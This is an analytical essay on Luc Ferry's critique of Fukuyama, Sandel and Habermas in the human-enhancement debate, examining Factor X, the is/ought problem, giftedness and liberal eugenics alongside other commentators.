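# Luc Ferry's critique of Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas on human enhancement

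## Ferry's 2016 book and the dispute over enhancement

Human enhancement is the use of medicine or biotechnology to improve a healthy person's capacities rather than to treat a disease. It covers drugs that sharpen attention, treatments that might slow ageing, and changes to the genes of an embryo. Transhumanism is the movement in favour of enhancement. People who oppose enhancement on principle, but usually accept ordinary medical treatment, are called bioconservatives, often by transhumanists. Three of the best known are the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama, the American political philosopher Michael Sandel and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Fukuyama fears that enhancement would undermine the natural basis of morality, Sandel that it would weaken our sense of life as a gift, and Habermas that it would limit the freedom of a child whose parents have chosen some of its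 genes.

Luc Ferry (born 1951), a French philosopher and former education minister, is a secular humanist who defends human freedom and human rights without basing them on religion. He discusses Fukuyama, Sandel and Habermas in the second chapter of *La révolution transhumaniste* (Plon, 2016), a book for the general reader that also covers companies such as Uber and Airbnb. The chapter's title refers to an "antinomy" of biotechnologies. In Kant's philosophy, an antinomy is a pair of contradictory claims, each supported by an apparently sound argument. Ferry presents the bioconservatives' position as the thesis and that of the "bioprogressives", who favour enhancement, as the antithesis.

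### Therapy and enhancement

Ferry writes that for most of medicine's history, its only model was repair. The Greek doctor restored the body's harmony much as the judge restored the city's, and relied on a fixed distinction between the normal and the pathological. Enhancement does not fit that distinction, because the person who asks for it is not ill.

Transhumanists reply that the line between therapy and enhancement is hard to draw, and Ferry gives many examples that support them. Surgeons have operated on ugliness for a century, though it is not a disease. Vaccines are given to people who are not sick. Drugs against the decline of old age could go in either category. Ferry also describes an electronic chip for people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that gradually blinds some 40,000 people in France. Surgeons implant the chip behind the retina, where it turns light into electrical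 signals that travel down the optic nerve, so an operation meant as a cure also produces a hybrid of human and machine.

Transhumanists also hold that the line would have no moral importance even if we could draw it. Ferry gives their favourite example, in which two men are both 1.45 metres tall, one because of a childhood illness and the other because his healthy parents are very short. Both suffer from their height in a society that prizes tallness, so transhumanists see no reason for a doctor to help only one of them.

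This claim differs from the one about blurred borders and needs its own defence, since the border between childhood and adulthood is also blurred and we still treat it as important. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (2013), himself sympathetic to a moderate transhumanism, reports two reasons for keeping the distinction. The first is that a successful therapy ends when the patient is cured, whereas enhancement responds to desire and may have no end even when it works. The second is that if doctors supply enhancements, people may begin to treat normal states as disorders in order to justify the treatment. Neither point refutes the example of the two short men, but both suggest that the distinction matters for reasons beyond how much a particular patient suffers.

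### Four official reports

Ferry credits four reports with making transhumanism respectable, or at least impossible to ignore. The earliest, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (written in 2002, published in 2003), was sponsored by the US National Science Foundation and urged heavy public investment in enhancement, partly on grounds of economic competition and national security.

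*Beyond Therapy*, which the President's Council on Bioethics published in 2003, took the opposite line. The council, whose members George W. Bush had appointed, examined four hopes that people place in biotechnology: better children, superior performance, ageless bodies and happy souls. In each case it argued against going beyond treatment. Hottois says its reasoning appeals to human nature and dignity and celebrates human limits, from the genetic lottery at birth to ageing and death, and he detects a religious inspiration throughout. Ferry notes the report's alarmed tone and observes that the council would hardly have written that way about a project it thought impossible.

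Sandel and Fukuyama both sat on this council, and Ferry says that their influence on the report was decisive. Hottois confirms that they were members but does not confirm their influence. He names Leon Kass, known for defending the "wisdom of repugnance", as the chairman. *Beyond Therapy* is therefore better read as a document from the same camp than as a statement of Sandel's or Fukuyama's own argument, which is found in their books.

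In Europe, an expert group reporting to the European Commission in 2004, with the German philosopher Alfred Nordmann as rapporteur, rejected engineering minds and bodies and wanted technology to serve social improvement instead. The European Parliament's *Human Enhancement* (2009), by German and Dutch researchers, took a position between a complete ban and laissez-faire. Ferry likes this last report best, but he makes it sound somewhat closer to his own view than it was by presenting it as a more cautious relative of the enthusiastic American report. Hottois, who quotes it at length, shows that it recommended a "reasoned restrictive approach", gave priority to therapy and warned against encouraging visions of extreme progress. The report did say that attempts to ridicule transhumanists had been "futile", a word that appears as "ridiculous" in Ferry's quotation.

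### The two sides in Buchanan's words

Ferry sets out the antinomy by translating the opening lines of *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), by the American philosopher Allen Buchanan. In them Buchanan, who defends enhancement, summarizes the case against it and then gives his own answer.

Opponents of enhancement argue that, for the first time, humans can shape their own biology and even their genome. But the organism is a finely balanced whole, the product of a long and demanding evolution, and opponents think it would be unreasonable to vandalise the work of evolution's "Master Engineer" in order to be better than well. They consider our present condition imperfect but satisfactory, so the risk is not worth running. They also argue that people who want enhancement really want perfection, a desire at odds with gratitude for what we have already received.

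Buchanan thinks all of this is "dead wrong". He argues that human beings have always altered their own biology. Farming, cities and long-distance transport set off new processes of natural selection and mixed populations that had been genetically isolated. The organism is not a balanced whole, because evolution produces only provisional solutions to passing problems. He compares evolution to an agitated, blind and morally insensitive tinkerer. Millions of people live in far from satisfactory conditions, and even the fortunate may need enhancement to keep what they have, since pollution and global warming may call for greater intelligence, and perhaps greater moral capacities, than we now possess. Finally, wanting to improve something is different from wanting it perfect, and people can value what they have while recognizing that preserving it requires change.

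Buchanan's answer is the stronger of the two as an account of evolution. Natural selection is not directed at our welfare, and nobody who accepts this can treat the genome as a masterpiece. His point about history is weaker. The first farmers changed the human gene pool unintentionally, which does not show that deliberately choosing a particular child's genes raises no new moral question.

Another problem is that Ferry relies on Buchanan to present both sides. Buchanan thinks the bioconservative thesis is worthless, and his summary of it fits the three authors unevenly. Fukuyama, in a passage Ferry quotes, allows that evolution may be a blind process and claims only that it follows a strict logic of adaptation. The lines on gratitude and perfection do resemble Sandel. The summary omits Habermas's objection, which concerns the relation between parents and child.

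### Ferry's own position

Ferry belongs to neither camp. He argues from what he calls a non-naturalist humanism, a tradition he traces from the Renaissance philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola through Kant to Husserl and Sartre. Its central claim is that human beings are moral because they can depart from their nature, whatever traits they share. On this view, an animal follows the instincts of its species, while a human being can step back from nature, judge it from outside and act against it.

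If Ferry is right, changing human biology does not by itself remove the foundation of morality, but it cannot make us good either. He writes that good and evil depend on our freedom, and that nothing can make freedom "better" in advance. His humanism removes one reason to forbid enhancement without giving a reason to pursue it.

Ferry thinks that some transhumanists belong to an honourable tradition. In 1795 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet asked whether the human species would improve in its natural constitution as well as in its knowledge and morals, and answered that nature had set no limit to our hopes. Ferry sees those who want to make human beings healthier and longer-lived, and so "more human", as heirs to this idea. He distinguishes them from posthumanists, who want to replace us with a new, partly or wholly artificial species, and whom he associates with the American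 inventor Ray Kurzweil. Ferry finds the posthumanist project philosophically absurd. He argues that a machine might imitate us perfectly in conversation and still feel nothing, because feeling requires a living body. He considers the materialism behind the project a metaphysical wager that no experiment could refute.

The separation between transhumanism and posthumanism is less clean than Ferry would like, as he partly admits. Transhumanism can lead to posthumanism, and a single author may slide from one to the other. In a 2003 manifesto that Ferry quotes, the transhumanist Max More looks forward to a "transhuman or posthuman" condition as if the difference hardly mattered. Ferry is proposing how the words should be used, and transhumanists have not always used them that way.

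Ferry considers stopping everything and allowing everything equally untenable. He argues against a general ban by imagining that doctors could eradicate Huntington's disease or cystic fibrosis in the embryo, but only through germline modification, a genetic change that later generations inherit. He thinks nobody could seriously oppose this, and that parents' love for their children would overcome any resistance. As evidence, he says that 97 per cent of pregnant women who learn that they might have a child with Down's syndrome choose abortion. He argues against allowing everything on the grounds that most of us would be horrified by hybrids of human, animal and machine. He therefore favours regulation, preferably international, but expects it to be difficult because the technologies develop very fast, few politicians understand them and the companies behind them are enormous. He adds that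 nobody should forbid anything on the basis of personal opinion alone, without reasoned argument.

The argument against a ban has two weaknesses. First, much of it is a prediction that people would evade the ban, but evasion alone would not make the ban a mistake. Second, all its examples concern avoiding illness or disability. Habermas, too, would let doctors remove a grave hereditary disease from an embryo, so the examples count against banning all germline modification, but not against banning enhancement.

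### Criticism of the chapter, and a warmer Ferry

Murilo Mariano Vilaça (2022), in *Transumanismo*, reviewed the Brazilian edition and recommended it as an introduction, with warnings. One concerns the chapter's opening, where Ferry writes that the most serious objections to transhumanism are not necessarily the most sophisticated but come from common sense. Ferry's example is medical risk. He asks whether we can be sure that irreversible changes to the germline will make things better and not monstrous. Vilaça finds this odd, because if common sense supplied the best objections, specialists could offer nothing that anyone else couldn't think of. He says it is a truism that new techniques carry risks. This is true of therapy as well, and defenders of enhancement such as Buchanan and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom discuss those risks themselves.

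Vilaça is right that everyone in the debate already knows this point. It may still be the most serious objection, because an error in the germline passes to people who never consented to it.

Vilaça's more serious complaint is that Ferry leaves untouched the central question of who has the better reasons for prohibiting or permitting enhancement. This is too strong, since Ferry dismisses Fukuyama's main argument outright and raises four objections to Habermas that Vilaça himself calls pertinent. But Ferry never draws an overall conclusion from these criticisms. He ends his discussion of Habermas by saying that the debate is far from over and that some readers will feel closer to his opponents than to him. Vilaça agrees with Ferry that enhancement needs worldwide regulation, if possible before the techniques arrive, and notes that neither of them has a scheme to propose. Ferry also presents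 Sandel and Habermas as critics of transhumanism, but Vilaça points out that, unlike Fukuyama, they never use the word in their books.

Ferry's later articles lean more clearly to one side. Ferry (2019), in *À quoi bon vivre deux cents ans ?*, again separated transhumanism from posthumanism and discussed what we might gain from a longer life. By the time of Ferry (2023), in *Qu'est-ce que le transhumanisme?*, he was defending the movement against its detractors, and he defined it by six ideas:

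- Medicine should add enhancement to therapy, without giving therapy up.
- The central aim is a longer youth and a longer healthy life, up to perhaps 150 years.
- Having fought social and economic inequality, societies should also fight the inequalities of the genetic lottery.
- Nature is neither sacred nor a moral model.
- Enhancement extends autonomy, by turning what we used to undergo into something we choose, much as marriage for love replaced marriage arranged by parents.
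- The quest for immortality and for conscious machines is a posthumanist delusion, and no part of transhumanism.

Ferry's tone toward transhumanism was warmer in 2023 than in 2016. In 2016 he introduced it as a "new ideology" with prophets and clerics. In 2023 he called its founders real scientists, "not ideologues", and described its drive to give individuals more freedom as "excellent". He said that if doctors can replace the faulty gene behind a child's grave illness, they must do it, and he saw no reason to refuse a heart that works better than the one his parents gave him.

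This warmth comes partly from a change in how Ferry defines transhumanism. In 2016 he gave it eight features, including materialism and a utilitarian, libertarian ethics, and counted Kurzweil's followers as one of its two main camps. In his later list he omits the ethics and assigns both materialism and Kurzweil's project to posthumanism, so the movement he now approves of excludes most of what he disliked. He still calls for legal regulation. The article does not mention Fukuyama, Sandel or Habermas, and his case against them is still the one he made in 2016.

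## Fukuyama: human nature as the basis of morality

Fukuyama became famous for arguing, first in a 1989 article, that liberal democracy might be the final form of human government. According to *Natural Right and Biotechnology* in the Claremont Review of Books, he admitted in 1999 that he could not answer the objection that history cannot end while science continues, because science may change the human beings whose needs democracy satisfies. He tried to answer it in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002).

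Fukuyama's (2002) main claim in *Sorry Our Souls Just Died*, an excerpt from the book, is that human nature exists, has given our species a stable continuity of experience and, together with religion, defines our most basic values. He argues that it also limits which political regimes can work, so a technology able to reshape us could harm liberal democracy. Obvious dangers such as new viruses worry him less, because people guard against threats they can see. He fears bargains of the kind Aldous Huxley imagined in *Brave New World*, in which medicine offers a longer life with reduced mental capacity, or relief from depression with a loss of creativity. He allows that all this may be a false alarm. In a talk on *Our Posthuman Future*, Fukuyama (2002) advises steering technology towards clearly therapeutic aims and away from redesigning human beings.

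### Natural rights and Factor X

The argument for this advice begins with rights, according to the podcaster Joseph Walker's *Notes on ‘Our Posthuman Future’, by Francis Fukuyama*. Rights could come from God, from nature, or from law and custom. Fukuyama leaves God aside because citizens rarely agree about religion. Law and custom vary from place to place, so they cannot support rights that hold everywhere, and nature is the only source left.

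Modern people demand to be recognized as equals, yet they differ in race, sex, culture, talent and wealth. Fukuyama reasons that if they have equal dignity, they must share some essential quality beneath these differences, which he calls Factor X. He refuses to identify it with any single trait, such as reason, language, moral choice or consciousness. In a passage that Walker quotes, he says it is "all of these qualities coming together in a human whole", and that every member of the species has a genetic endowment that allows them to become such a whole. He gives the emotions particular weight because they produce our purposes, wants and fears, and are therefore the source of human values. He considers them at least as important to our dignity as reason or moral choice.

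Genetic engineering could alter this endowment, perhaps in some people and not in others. Fukuyama agrees with Nietzsche that once nobody can say clearly who is human, hierarchy will return, because the strong will no longer have a reason to restrain themselves. He therefore considers genetic engineering of the human species the most important future development in biotechnology, even if it is a hundred years away.

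Any theory that bases morality on human nature must deal with the problem, associated with David Hume, that a statement of fact does not by itself imply anything about what someone ought to do. Fukuyama follows the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre in answering that concepts such as wanting, needing, happiness and health connect the two. Another objection is that nature is often ugly or immoral. Fukuyama replies that human nature does not translate simply into human rights, and that people have to discuss human ends rationally and decide which matter most.

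### Ferry and the smoker

Ferry illustrates the move from "is" to "ought" with the example of smoking. Science can establish that smoking is dangerous, but not that it is wrong. On Ferry's account, Fukuyama thinks that the will connects the two. The smoker does not want to die, smoking may kill him, and so giving up becomes a sort of imperative. Moral ends would then be present in nature, as Aristotle believed.

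Ferry says this argument does not hold up for three seconds. It produces only what Kant called a hypothetical imperative, a command of the form "if you want this, do that". A smoker who wants to stay healthy should stop. A smoker who prefers a life of excess to his health has no such reason and, if he harms nobody else, commits no moral fault. The facts about tobacco support prudent advice to people who want to be healthy, but they do not impose a duty on anyone.

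Ferry's alternative is his non-naturalist humanism, which bases morality on our freedom to depart from nature. He adds that anyone who rejects this freedom should speak of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, rather than ethics, because they can describe how human beings behave but cannot say how they ought to.

Ferry is right about the smoking example, since a desire for one's own health is self-interested and no duty to anyone else follows from it. But many human desires concern other people, and Fukuyama's appeal to the emotions covers those too. Curry, a researcher at the London School of Economics, defends a theory of this kind. Following Hume, he treats moral values as projections of desires that aim at the common good, and he argues that no version of the "naturalistic fallacy", the supposed mistake of drawing values from natural facts, rules this out. On this view moral imperatives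 remain hypothetical, but they apply to nearly everyone because nearly everyone has the relevant desires. They would not apply to a person who had none of those desires. Ferry would consider this fatal to the theory, while a follower of Hume would accept it as the truth about morality, and the smoking example cannot settle which of them is right.

Ferry also says that Fukuyama is too confined to American debates to understand the European tradition that separates morality from nature. This is unfair, because Fukuyama discusses that tradition and rejects it. *Entre la sacralisation de la vie et l'essentialisation de la nature humaine* (Le Dévédec, 2017) quotes the passages in which Fukuyama traces Kant's separation of morality from nature to Rousseau's idea that human beings can modify their own nature, and calls for a return to the tradition before Kant. Fukuyama also raises an objection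 close to Ferry's thesis. In the opening chapter of *Our Posthuman Future*, reproduced on Macmillan's page for the book, he imagines a critic who says that humans have no fixed characteristics except a general capability to choose what they want to be.

Ferry's own theory also has a gap. The ability to step back from instinct is another fact about human beings. It explains how they can obey or break a moral rule, but not what the rule is or why it binds them. Kant tried to explain both with the categorical imperative, a command that holds whatever a person wants. Ferry uses Kant's distinction to dismiss Fukuyama but does not explain how freedom produces duties.

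### What Ferry leaves out

Ferry never mentions Factor X in his discussion of Fukuyama, though it is meant to explain why all human beings have equal dignity. He attacks the idea that we can derive moral rules from natural facts. Someone could accept everything Ferry says about smoking and still believe that people have equal rights because of qualities they share by nature.

Ferry's humanism suggests a rival explanation, that dignity comes from freedom alone. But a newborn baby cannot judge nature from outside, and someone with advanced dementia may have lost the ability. If dignity required this ability, neither would have dignity. Ferry could answer that they belong to a kind of being that is capable of freedom, but that would bring him close to Fukuyama, who also appeals to membership of a biological species.

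Other critics address Factor X directly. Tobey, in *What's Really Wrong with Genetic Enhancement*, calls it circular and incomplete. If Factor X is the bundle of traits that makes a whole human being, then only humans can have it, by definition, and it does not explain why being human matters. Walker asks whether Fukuyama would have denied natural rights to Neanderthals, or given them a separate set based on a "Factor Y". A reviewer in *The Christian Century* agrees with Fukuyama that rights need an account of human nature, but finds his account thin and asks what has become of faith, hope and love.

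The main weakness of Factor X in the dispute over enhancement is its vagueness about how much people could change without losing it. A gene that protected people from heart disease or improved their memory would leave reason, language and the emotions in place. Factor X gives grounds for opposing changes that would destroy our common endowment or divide humanity into different kinds, but little reason to oppose smaller ones, unless many of them together would eventually have the same effect.

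### The cost of longer lives

Ferry has more respect for another of Fukuyama's arguments, that individual choices affect everyone else. If most people chose to give up 30 per cent of their functions to live ten years longer, society as a whole would have to pay to keep them alive. Fukuyama says this is already happening in countries with rapidly ageing populations, such as Japan, Italy and Germany. In an extreme case, extending life indefinitely would force states to restrict births severely.

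Ferry accepts that the cost is real and asks what Fukuyama proposes to do about it. He asks whether doctors should refuse to treat a smoker's lung cancer or an alcoholic's cirrhosis. He also asks at what age treatment of the old should stop, whether an ethics committee would choose between seventy, eighty and ninety, and whether the state should forbid rich people to pay for extra years of life. Ferry adds that he is no longer young and would be glad of another ten years, even as an old man.

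These are good questions for anyone who would make cost a universal principle of medicine, but Fukuyama does not need such a principle. A government could keep treating every old person who falls ill and still decline to fund research likely to add years of frailty. Fukuyama's argument also depends heavily on the loss of functions in old age. Transhumanists hope to prolong youth, and Ferry insisted in 2023 that nobody wants to create a nation of senile people in wheelchairs. If transhumanists succeed, much of the cost of care will disappear, but the pressure to limit births will remain. Fukuyama's objection stands if medicine extends life faster than it extends health.

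Fukuyama has since acknowledged the political difficulty. In an interview with Walker, *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, he said that nobody wants to die, so there is no political support for dying earlier. He also said that the knowledge people accumulate over a long life tends to become rigid and lose touch with a changing world, a problem that better health would not solve.

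### Evolution, altruism and atrocity

Ferry also attributes to Fukuyama the belief that nature is a harmonious, just and good order that human beings should follow. He treats evolutionary ethics as the extreme form of this belief and the philosopher Michael Ruse as its representative. Ruse distinguishes biological altruism, as when ants help one another carry a dead insect, from ethical altruism, such as Mother Teresa's. Only ethical altruism requires an awareness of values, but Ruse holds that it also comes from natural selection, because nature made us cooperate by filling us with sincerely altruistic thoughts. In Ferry's summary, Darwin's followers believe that evolution has selected something like an egalitarian morality of human rights.

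Ferry responds by listing the Armenian genocide, the Second World War and its 60 million dead, the Shoah, the victims of communism, and the massacres in Cambodia, Rwanda, Yugoslavia and Syria. He doubts that a species with this record is mainly concerned with cooperation. Where people do respect strangers, he credits a painful break with nature and a highly developed democratic culture. He adds that parents spend years teaching children basic civility, which would be unnecessary if morality were natural.

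The atrocities are strong evidence against the claim that evolution has given us respect for all human beings, but poor evidence against the more modest claim that we evolved to cooperate within groups. People who are loyal to their own group may be ruthless towards outsiders, and a genocide requires a great deal of cooperation among the killers. The point about children is also weak, since they take years to master a language too, and few people would conclude that human beings have no natural capacity for it.

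Fukuyama doesn't need nature to be harmonious either. In the Carnegie Council's *Ethics Matter Political Scientist and Economist Francis Fukuyama* (2011), he traced his view to Aristotle's idea that human beings are political by nature and meant to live in society. His interviewer described him as believing that our innate traits lead as much to cooperation as to conflict.

The anthropologist Robin Fox made a better objection than Ferry's. The National Interest's *The Ground and Nature of Human Rights* reports Fox's warning that rights based on human nature might include a man's "right" to impregnate women from a tribe whose members had killed his offspring. Fox can grant that evolution shaped our desires and still deny that this makes them right. Fukuyama's best answer is that rational discussion must rank our natural ends and reject some of them. But this concedes a good deal to Ferry,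 because if we need reason to choose among our natural desires, the standard for choosing comes from something other than human nature.

In 2023 Ferry added that nature, left to itself, eliminates the sick, the old and the disabled, just as predators catch the antelope with a broken leg first. He calls pensions, free medical care and the protection of disabled people radically unnatural because they go against this process. He says that only the Nazis could take natural selection as a moral model.

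This argument refutes the view that society should copy natural selection, but Fukuyama doesn't hold that view. He appeals to human nature, which is a product of evolution, and a cruel process can produce creatures capable of kindness. The wish to care for a sick child is probably as natural as the disease. The welfare state may therefore oppose natural selection while relying on sympathies that natural selection helped to create.

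### The biology of freedom

Ferry accepts that we are animals. He regards our genes as part of the situation in which we choose, but denies that they determine the choice. Yet a creature needs a certain kind of brain to step back from its impulses. Brain injuries can damage this ability, and a drug or a genetic change might too. So even if, as Ferry writes, nothing can make freedom "better" in advance, it could still be made worse.

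Suppose that parents could have children who were healthy, cheerful and unable to question whatever others had planned for them. Ferry would have to object to this change in their biology. He must therefore share a narrower version of Fukuyama's worry. He has reason to protect the biological conditions of freedom, but not the rest of human nature, such as the present length of our lives.

Those conditions may be more extensive than Ferry expects. He thinks feeling requires a living body. If Fukuyama is right that our purposes come from our emotions, a person whose emotions had been flattened would have few purposes left to choose between. A humanist who cares only about freedom would then also have to protect much of our emotional nature.

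### The political argument

Ferry treats Fukuyama mainly as a moral philosopher and leaves aside liberal democracy, Fukuyama's starting point. Bourgois (2019), in *A political criticism of transhumanism*, puts it at the centre. In this reading, Fukuyama holds that human nature supports the political order and explains the triumph of liberal democracy, that enhancement threatens to restart history, and that the only solution is strict control of biotechnology. Bourgois thinks this view has limitations but has become central to bioconservatism. Fukuyama and Ferry are closer in practice than Ferry's scorn suggests, since both want regulation. However, Fukuyama would limit biotechnology to therapy and Ferry would not.

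Le Dévédec is more critical of Fukuyama than Bourgois is, but in one respect more generous than Ferry. He thinks it is legitimate to ask whether technical control over birth and death would damage political life, and he notes that Hannah Arendt based the human capacity for political action on the fact that new people are constantly being born. But he thinks Fukuyama mishandles the question by turning human nature into a fixed essence that justifies one regime. For Le Dévédec, who draws on the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, democracy is the capacity to question society's institutions. Citizens who believe that human nature has already settled what their institutions should be have less reason to question them.

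Ferry and Le Dévédec both reject the idea that human nature dictates how we should live. Ferry wants to defend the individual's moral freedom, while Le Dévédec is defending a society's freedom to remake itself. Le Dévédec accuses both Fukuyama and the transhumanists of turning a political debate into a biological one. He also regards Fukuyama's appeal to nature as ideological support for American neoconservatism, though this would not make Fukuyama's argument unsound.

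Hottois, whom Le Dévédec quotes, makes the more serious charge that Fukuyama treats human nature as contingent and easily altered when he warns about biotechnology, but as a necessary essence when he justifies liberal democracy. This counts against the claim that history had to end in liberal democracy. It does not count against the weaker claim that democracy suits human beings as they are now, since human nature can be stable for thousands of years and still be open to change by a new technology. Walker points out a different problem with the weaker claim. If democracy is good because it suits our nature, it is unclear why we should preserve it for beings whose nature is different.

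The best defence of Fukuyama combines a principle that Ferry accepts, that all human beings should have equal rights, with a prediction about genetic engineering. People find it easier to treat one another as equals when their differences are small compared with what they have in common. Genetic engineering would probably reach some families and countries long before others, and it could create differences too large to ignore. Fukuyama expects such a world to be more hierarchical and full of social conflict. This argument avoids Hume's problem because it starts from a moral principle instead of deriving morality from nature, and it does not require anyone to believe that nature is good.

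Masters and slaves shared the same human nature, so a common nature does not guarantee equality. Losing it might still make equality harder to defend, and Ferry does not address that possibility in his replies to Fukuyama. This argument supports limits on enhancements that create unequal groups, or measures to give everyone access to them. It does not justify a ban on all enhancement, since a treatment that improved everyone's memory would not divide humanity.

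## Sandel: life as a gift

Sandel objects to the attitude of the people who want enhancement, and his objection does not depend on what enhancement would do to human nature. In *The Case Against Perfection*, an essay for *The Atlantic Monthly* (2004) that he expanded into a book of the same title (2007), he asks what would be wrong with enhancement if it were safe and available to everyone.

Sandel begins by rejecting two common objections to enhancement. The first is that parents who choose a child's genes take away the child's freedom. Sandel replies that no child chooses its own genes, and that if parents don't choose them, they are left to chance. The objection also doesn't explain our unease about adults who enhance themselves. The second is that enhanced athletes would have an unfair advantage. Sandel replies that some athletes have always had better genes than others, and we do not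 think this makes sport unfair.

Sandel is troubled by the "drive to mastery", the ambition to remake nature, including human nature, to serve our purposes and satisfy our desires. He thinks this ambition makes us lose sight of the giftedness of life. Recognizing this giftedness means accepting that we owe our talents only partly to ourselves, and that some things are not ours to use as we please.

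### Sport and parenthood

Sandel compares two baseball players. Pete Rose had no great natural gifts and excelled through determination, while Joe DiMaggio played with effortless grace. If both had taken drugs, people who think sport rewards effort would be more disappointed in Rose, because drugs are a shortcut. Sandel thinks the point of sport is excellence, which partly consists in displaying gifts the athlete did nothing to earn. Nobody believes that a mediocre basketball player who trains harder than Michael Jordan deserves a bigger contract. Sandel therefore sees enhancement as a kind of "high-tech striving" that corrupts sport by leaving no room for gifts.

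Ferry quotes Sandel's joke that our admiration will pass from the player to his pharmacist, and treats it as the conclusion of the chapter on sport. In the essay, the joke is part of the argument that enhancement reduces the athlete's own agency, and Sandel goes on to say that this loss of agency is not the main problem.

The argument is persuasive for sport, which exists partly to display natural talent, but much other work has a different purpose. Gordon (2024), in *Cognitive Enhancement, Hyperagency, and Responsibility Explosion*, imagines an oncologist who can diagnose cancer faster because of cognitive enhancement. Few patients would think this doctor had corrupted medicine.

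Parenthood is Sandel's other main example. We choose friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but we do not choose our children. Parenthood therefore teaches what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden", a readiness to accept what we did not ask for. Sandel thinks parents who design a child damage the relationship and lose a chance to learn humility, even if they do not tyrannize the child.

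Sandel thinks parents have a duty to help their children develop. A critic could object that if parents may pay for tutors, piano lessons and tennis camps, they may also pay for better genes. Sandel accepts the comparison, but he thinks ambitious "hyperparenting" already shows too much desire for mastery. He connects it with the rising use of stimulants such as Ritalin, which 5 to 6 per cent of American children were taking by one paediatrician's estimate. His position is consistent, but it makes biotechnology only one symptom of a wider fault. A relaxed parent who chose one gene might show less of that fault than a parent who filled every afternoon with lessons.

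A review in La Vie des idées questions Sandel's premise that parental love is unconditional, which he presents as at once a fact, a principle and a norm. If parents do love their children whatever their traits, choosing a few traits need not threaten that love. If they merely ought to, some already fail for reasons unrelated to genetics, and others could choose a gene for good memory and still love a forgetful child.

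Kahane (2011), in *Mastery Without Mystery*, adds that parents already decide when to have children and with whom. If more chance improved family life, we could assign spouses by lottery, which nobody wants. He thinks that parents learn openness mainly from a child's developing will, which an enhanced child would also have. He also distinguishes mastery from wilfulness, since parents who try to give a child a good life are guided by a standard outside their own wishes. This is a good defence of thoughtful parents, but a weaker one of the buyers Sandel describes, who offered $50,000 for an egg from a tall, athletic woman with high exam scores.

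### Eugenics without coercion

Liberal eugenics is genetic selection or modification chosen by parents rather than the state. Its defenders hold that coercion and unfairness made the old eugenics wrong. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "genetic supermarket" in which parents would order the traits they wanted for their children and no central authority would decide the future of the species.

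Sandel compares two American sperm banks. Robert Graham opened the Repository for Germinal Choice in 1980 to improve humanity's "germ plasm", and hoped to stock it with Nobel laureates' sperm. California Cryobank is a business with no such mission, but it accepts fewer than 5 per cent of the men who apply. Its ideal donor is six feet tall, with brown eyes, blond hair, dimples and a college degree, because customers want those traits. Sandel argues that anyone troubled by the eugenics of Graham's bank should be equally troubled by Cryobank, since both turn children into products of deliberate design.

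Ferry reports this as the view that coercion makes no fundamental difference. Sandel's stated conclusion is only that removing coercion "does not vindicate eugenics", so he can consistently regard forced sterilization as much worse than a catalogue of donors. His comparison of Graham's bank with Cryobank is effective against anyone who thinks consent settles every question. But some people may dislike Graham's bank because he spoke of "retrograde humans", not because his customers chose donors, and they have no reason to condemn Cryobank.

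### Can there be a gift without a giver?

Ferry acknowledges that seeing life as a gift does not require religious belief. A believer may say that God gave us our talents, and an unbeliever may say that nature did. As Ferry reads him, Sandel cares that these talents come from something beyond human beings. Sandel calls the idea partly religious but says that its appeal reaches beyond religion.

Anantharaman (2025), in *Against Public‐Facing Religious Bio‐Restrictionism*, disagrees, arguing that if our abilities were a gift from our parents or the political community, our parents could choose to improve them or citizens could vote to do so. Improving them would be off limits to everyone only if they were a gift from God.

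Hauskeller (2011) gives the most careful defence of Sandel in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*. He points out that people feel grateful for their health, or for being alive, without having anyone to thank. They know that they did nothing to earn these things and might not have had them. An atheist can therefore make sense of giftedness, but it does not follow that anyone must leave a gift unaltered, since a person who is grateful for an inherited house may still add a room.

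Hauskeller avoids this difficulty by reading Sandel as saying that enhancement is unwise because it impoverishes our lives, not that it is immoral. This reading fits awkwardly with Sandel's phrase "the deepest moral objection". It also weakens the case for a ban, because a belief about what makes life rich, though a reason to refuse enhancement for oneself, is a poor reason to forbid it to people who don't share that belief.

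### Healing and mastery

The reviewer in La Vie des idées asks whether everything we are given is good. Leon Kass, though an opponent of enhancement, raised the same difficulty, noting that nature also gives us smallpox, malaria and cancer. Hauskeller replies that something given is a gift only if it is good, or at least appears so, which means a healthy body counts as a gift but a disease normally does not.

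Sandel likewise says that medicine honours nature, because healing a sick child allows the child's natural capacities to flourish rather than overriding them. He includes preventing illness as well as curing it, so his view condemns neither surgery on an injured knee nor vaccination, even though a vaccine gives patients an immunity they were not born with.

Sandel's distinction between healing and mastery depends mainly on the idea of health, and giftedness adds little to it. We have to decide that a trait is good before we can call it a gift. Sandel admits that some cases fall between healing and mastery. For example, a drug that reversed the ordinary memory loss of old age would cure no disease, but it would restore an ability the person once had.

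Ageing is the case that matters most to Ferry. If it is a harm, by Hauskeller's own test it is not a gift, and resisting it shows no ingratitude. Hauskeller answers that life is a gift we should pass on, and that by dying we make room for others. He thinks people who want to abolish ageing want to keep life for themselves. This is unfair to those who want their parents or spouses to live longer, a wish Ferry mentions alongside the fear of one's own death. Hauskeller's argument also has much less force against another twenty healthy years than against living for ever.

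### Humility, innocence and solidarity

Sandel says that losing our sense that life is a gift would transform humility, responsibility and solidarity in our moral life. Ferry describes the change in responsibility as a loss of innocence, because people could no longer say that their traits were nobody's fault.

The loss of humility would begin in the family and spread. Parents used to specifying their children's traits would be less able to live with the unexpected, and Sandel compares the resulting world to a huge gated community. The loss of innocence would follow from having more choices. A coach who can now blame a basketball player for standing in the wrong place may one day blame him for being too short. Parents would be held responsible for the traits they chose and those they failed to choose.

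Gordon accepts that greater abilities probably bring greater responsibilities. Someone who has taken a resuscitation course, for example, has a duty to help a stranger who collapses on a railway platform that they didn't have before. But she rejects the assumption that enhanced people would probably fail to meet their new responsibilities and be worse off as a result. The example supports her, since nobody would advise against taking the course. However, Gordon is discussing people who enhance their own minds. Parents who enhance a child would be responsible for someone else's traits, and would have to guess what that person will want.

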